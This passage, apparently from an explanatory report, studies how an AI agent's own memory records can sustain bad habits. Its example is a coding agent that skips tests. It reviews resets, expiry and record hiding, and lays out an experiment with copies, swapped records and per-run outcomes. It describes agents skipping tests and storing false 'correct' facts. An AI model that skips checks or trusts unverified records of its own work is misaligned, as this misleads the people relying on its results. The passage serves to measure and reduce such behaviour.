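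A full reset also loses useful lessons, promises and knowledge of unfinished work. A partial reset may fail because the remaining notes keep the old behaviour going, as may have happened with Tallam's agent.

Expiry removes old records gradually. This lets the agent recover faster from a bad start, but its record becomes noisier and it can lose rare lessons. Expiry also does not stop a runaway loop with b above 1.

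Removing records without checking them can discard most of the correct ones. Only 15 of the 144 answers that Haiku had marked as correct in its bank of facts were right. When Asadolahi and colleagues marked down 123 of the 144 at random, they included about 13 of the 15 right answers, and the grades' correlation with the truth fell from 0.22 to 0.06. Marking down the same number based on retrieved evidence left all 15 untouched. Expiry by age also ignores whether a record is right, although it isn't random.

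Software can leave out or shorten the model's past replies within a conversation. Huang and colleagues found that replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often matched or improved on the full conversation while using about an eighth of the context. Deleting the whole conversation, including the user's messages, did much more harm. They also trained a filter to predict when GPT-5.2 needed its old replies. It kept over 99% of the performance with the full history while using 87% of the text. Users are worse off when they refer back to something the software has removed.

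An agent could also read fewer past cases, but this would help only slightly. Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that the SQL agent's memory-to-behaviour coupling would be 0.15 with one case and 0.44 with eight. But its error rate with clean records would be 41% with one case and 31% with eight, because reading one case gives it less good work to learn from. With these values and the others unchanged, their model gives a long-run share of wrong trusted records of about 43% with one case and 48% with eight. The estimates come from runs in which the agent always read four cases, so they need a direct test.

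Hiding the record in a random share of jobs weakens the feedback more predictably. If the agent works without its record in a quarter of jobs, and behaves in those jobs as it would with a clean record, b falls by a quarter. An agent with b = 1.2 would have an effective b of 0.9, so a bad record would slowly fade instead of sustaining itself. But the agent also loses any help the record would have given in those jobs.

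Exploration can fill the gaps that selective logging leaves. The coding agent could test a random sample of small edits, though this would slow some jobs.

### How to test a design

A developer can test a particular agent by extending the experiment for detecting oscillation to more starting histories. As before, all copies would do the same jobs and read only their own records after the start, and a script would grade them. The test could use five groups of 50 copies, four with starting skip rates of 0%, 20%, 60% and 100%, and one with no record. Using several rates makes it easier to see whether behaviour changes abruptly as the starting rate rises.

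Dividing the difference between two groups' skip rates by the difference between the rates they read gives an estimate of b in each round. If copies that read 0% then skip 10% of tests, and copies that read 60% skip 40%, the estimate is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. With 40 jobs per copy, chance would typically move this estimate by about 0.02. In the next round the groups read 10% and 40%, so if b stays the same, their new rates should differ by 15 points. Repeating the calculation over several rounds and pairs of groups shows whether b depends on the recorded rate or changes with time.

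After several rounds, the developer would swap records between some high-rate and low-rate copies and leave everything else unchanged. Other copies would receive a blank record, or neutral text of the same length, as in the test by Huang and colleagues. This separates the effect of the record's content from the effect of a longer context.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups approach the same rate | The loop converges |
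| The gap between groups changes sign each round | The agent overcorrects |
| A gap persists, and behaviour follows the swapped record | The record keeps the early difference going |
| A gap persists, and behaviour stays with the copy | Other notes, logs or files preserve it |
| Copies with the same starting record split into two groups | Small early differences decide the outcome |

For the reviewer's log, changing the record should make no difference at all. If it does, some of the information is reaching the agent.

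The developer should run the same experiment with and without each remedy, and count completed jobs and time spent as well as skipped tests. Otherwise a remedy could look successful because the agent has stopped doing useful work.

The results should show where individual copies end up, along with the average. In one set of 20 runs by Chen and colleagues, the final store was 46% false on average, but no run ended near 46%. Half the runs ended with a mostly true store and half with a mostly false one. A developer who saw only the average would expect a moderately unreliable agent, but would get either a good one or a very bad one.

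Finding such splits takes many different sets of jobs. Chen and colleagues calculated that it would take 24 topics per model to detect a 40-point difference between models in the chance of ending mostly false, 44 to detect a 30-point difference, and 98 to detect a 20-point difference. Running more models on the same topics added little, since 45 runs on nine topics carried about as much information as 12 independent runs. Comparing a remedy with no remedy on the same topics is more efficient, because differences between topics largely cancel out. Each set of jobs should also run several times with different random draws, to separate the effect of the jobs from that of early luck.
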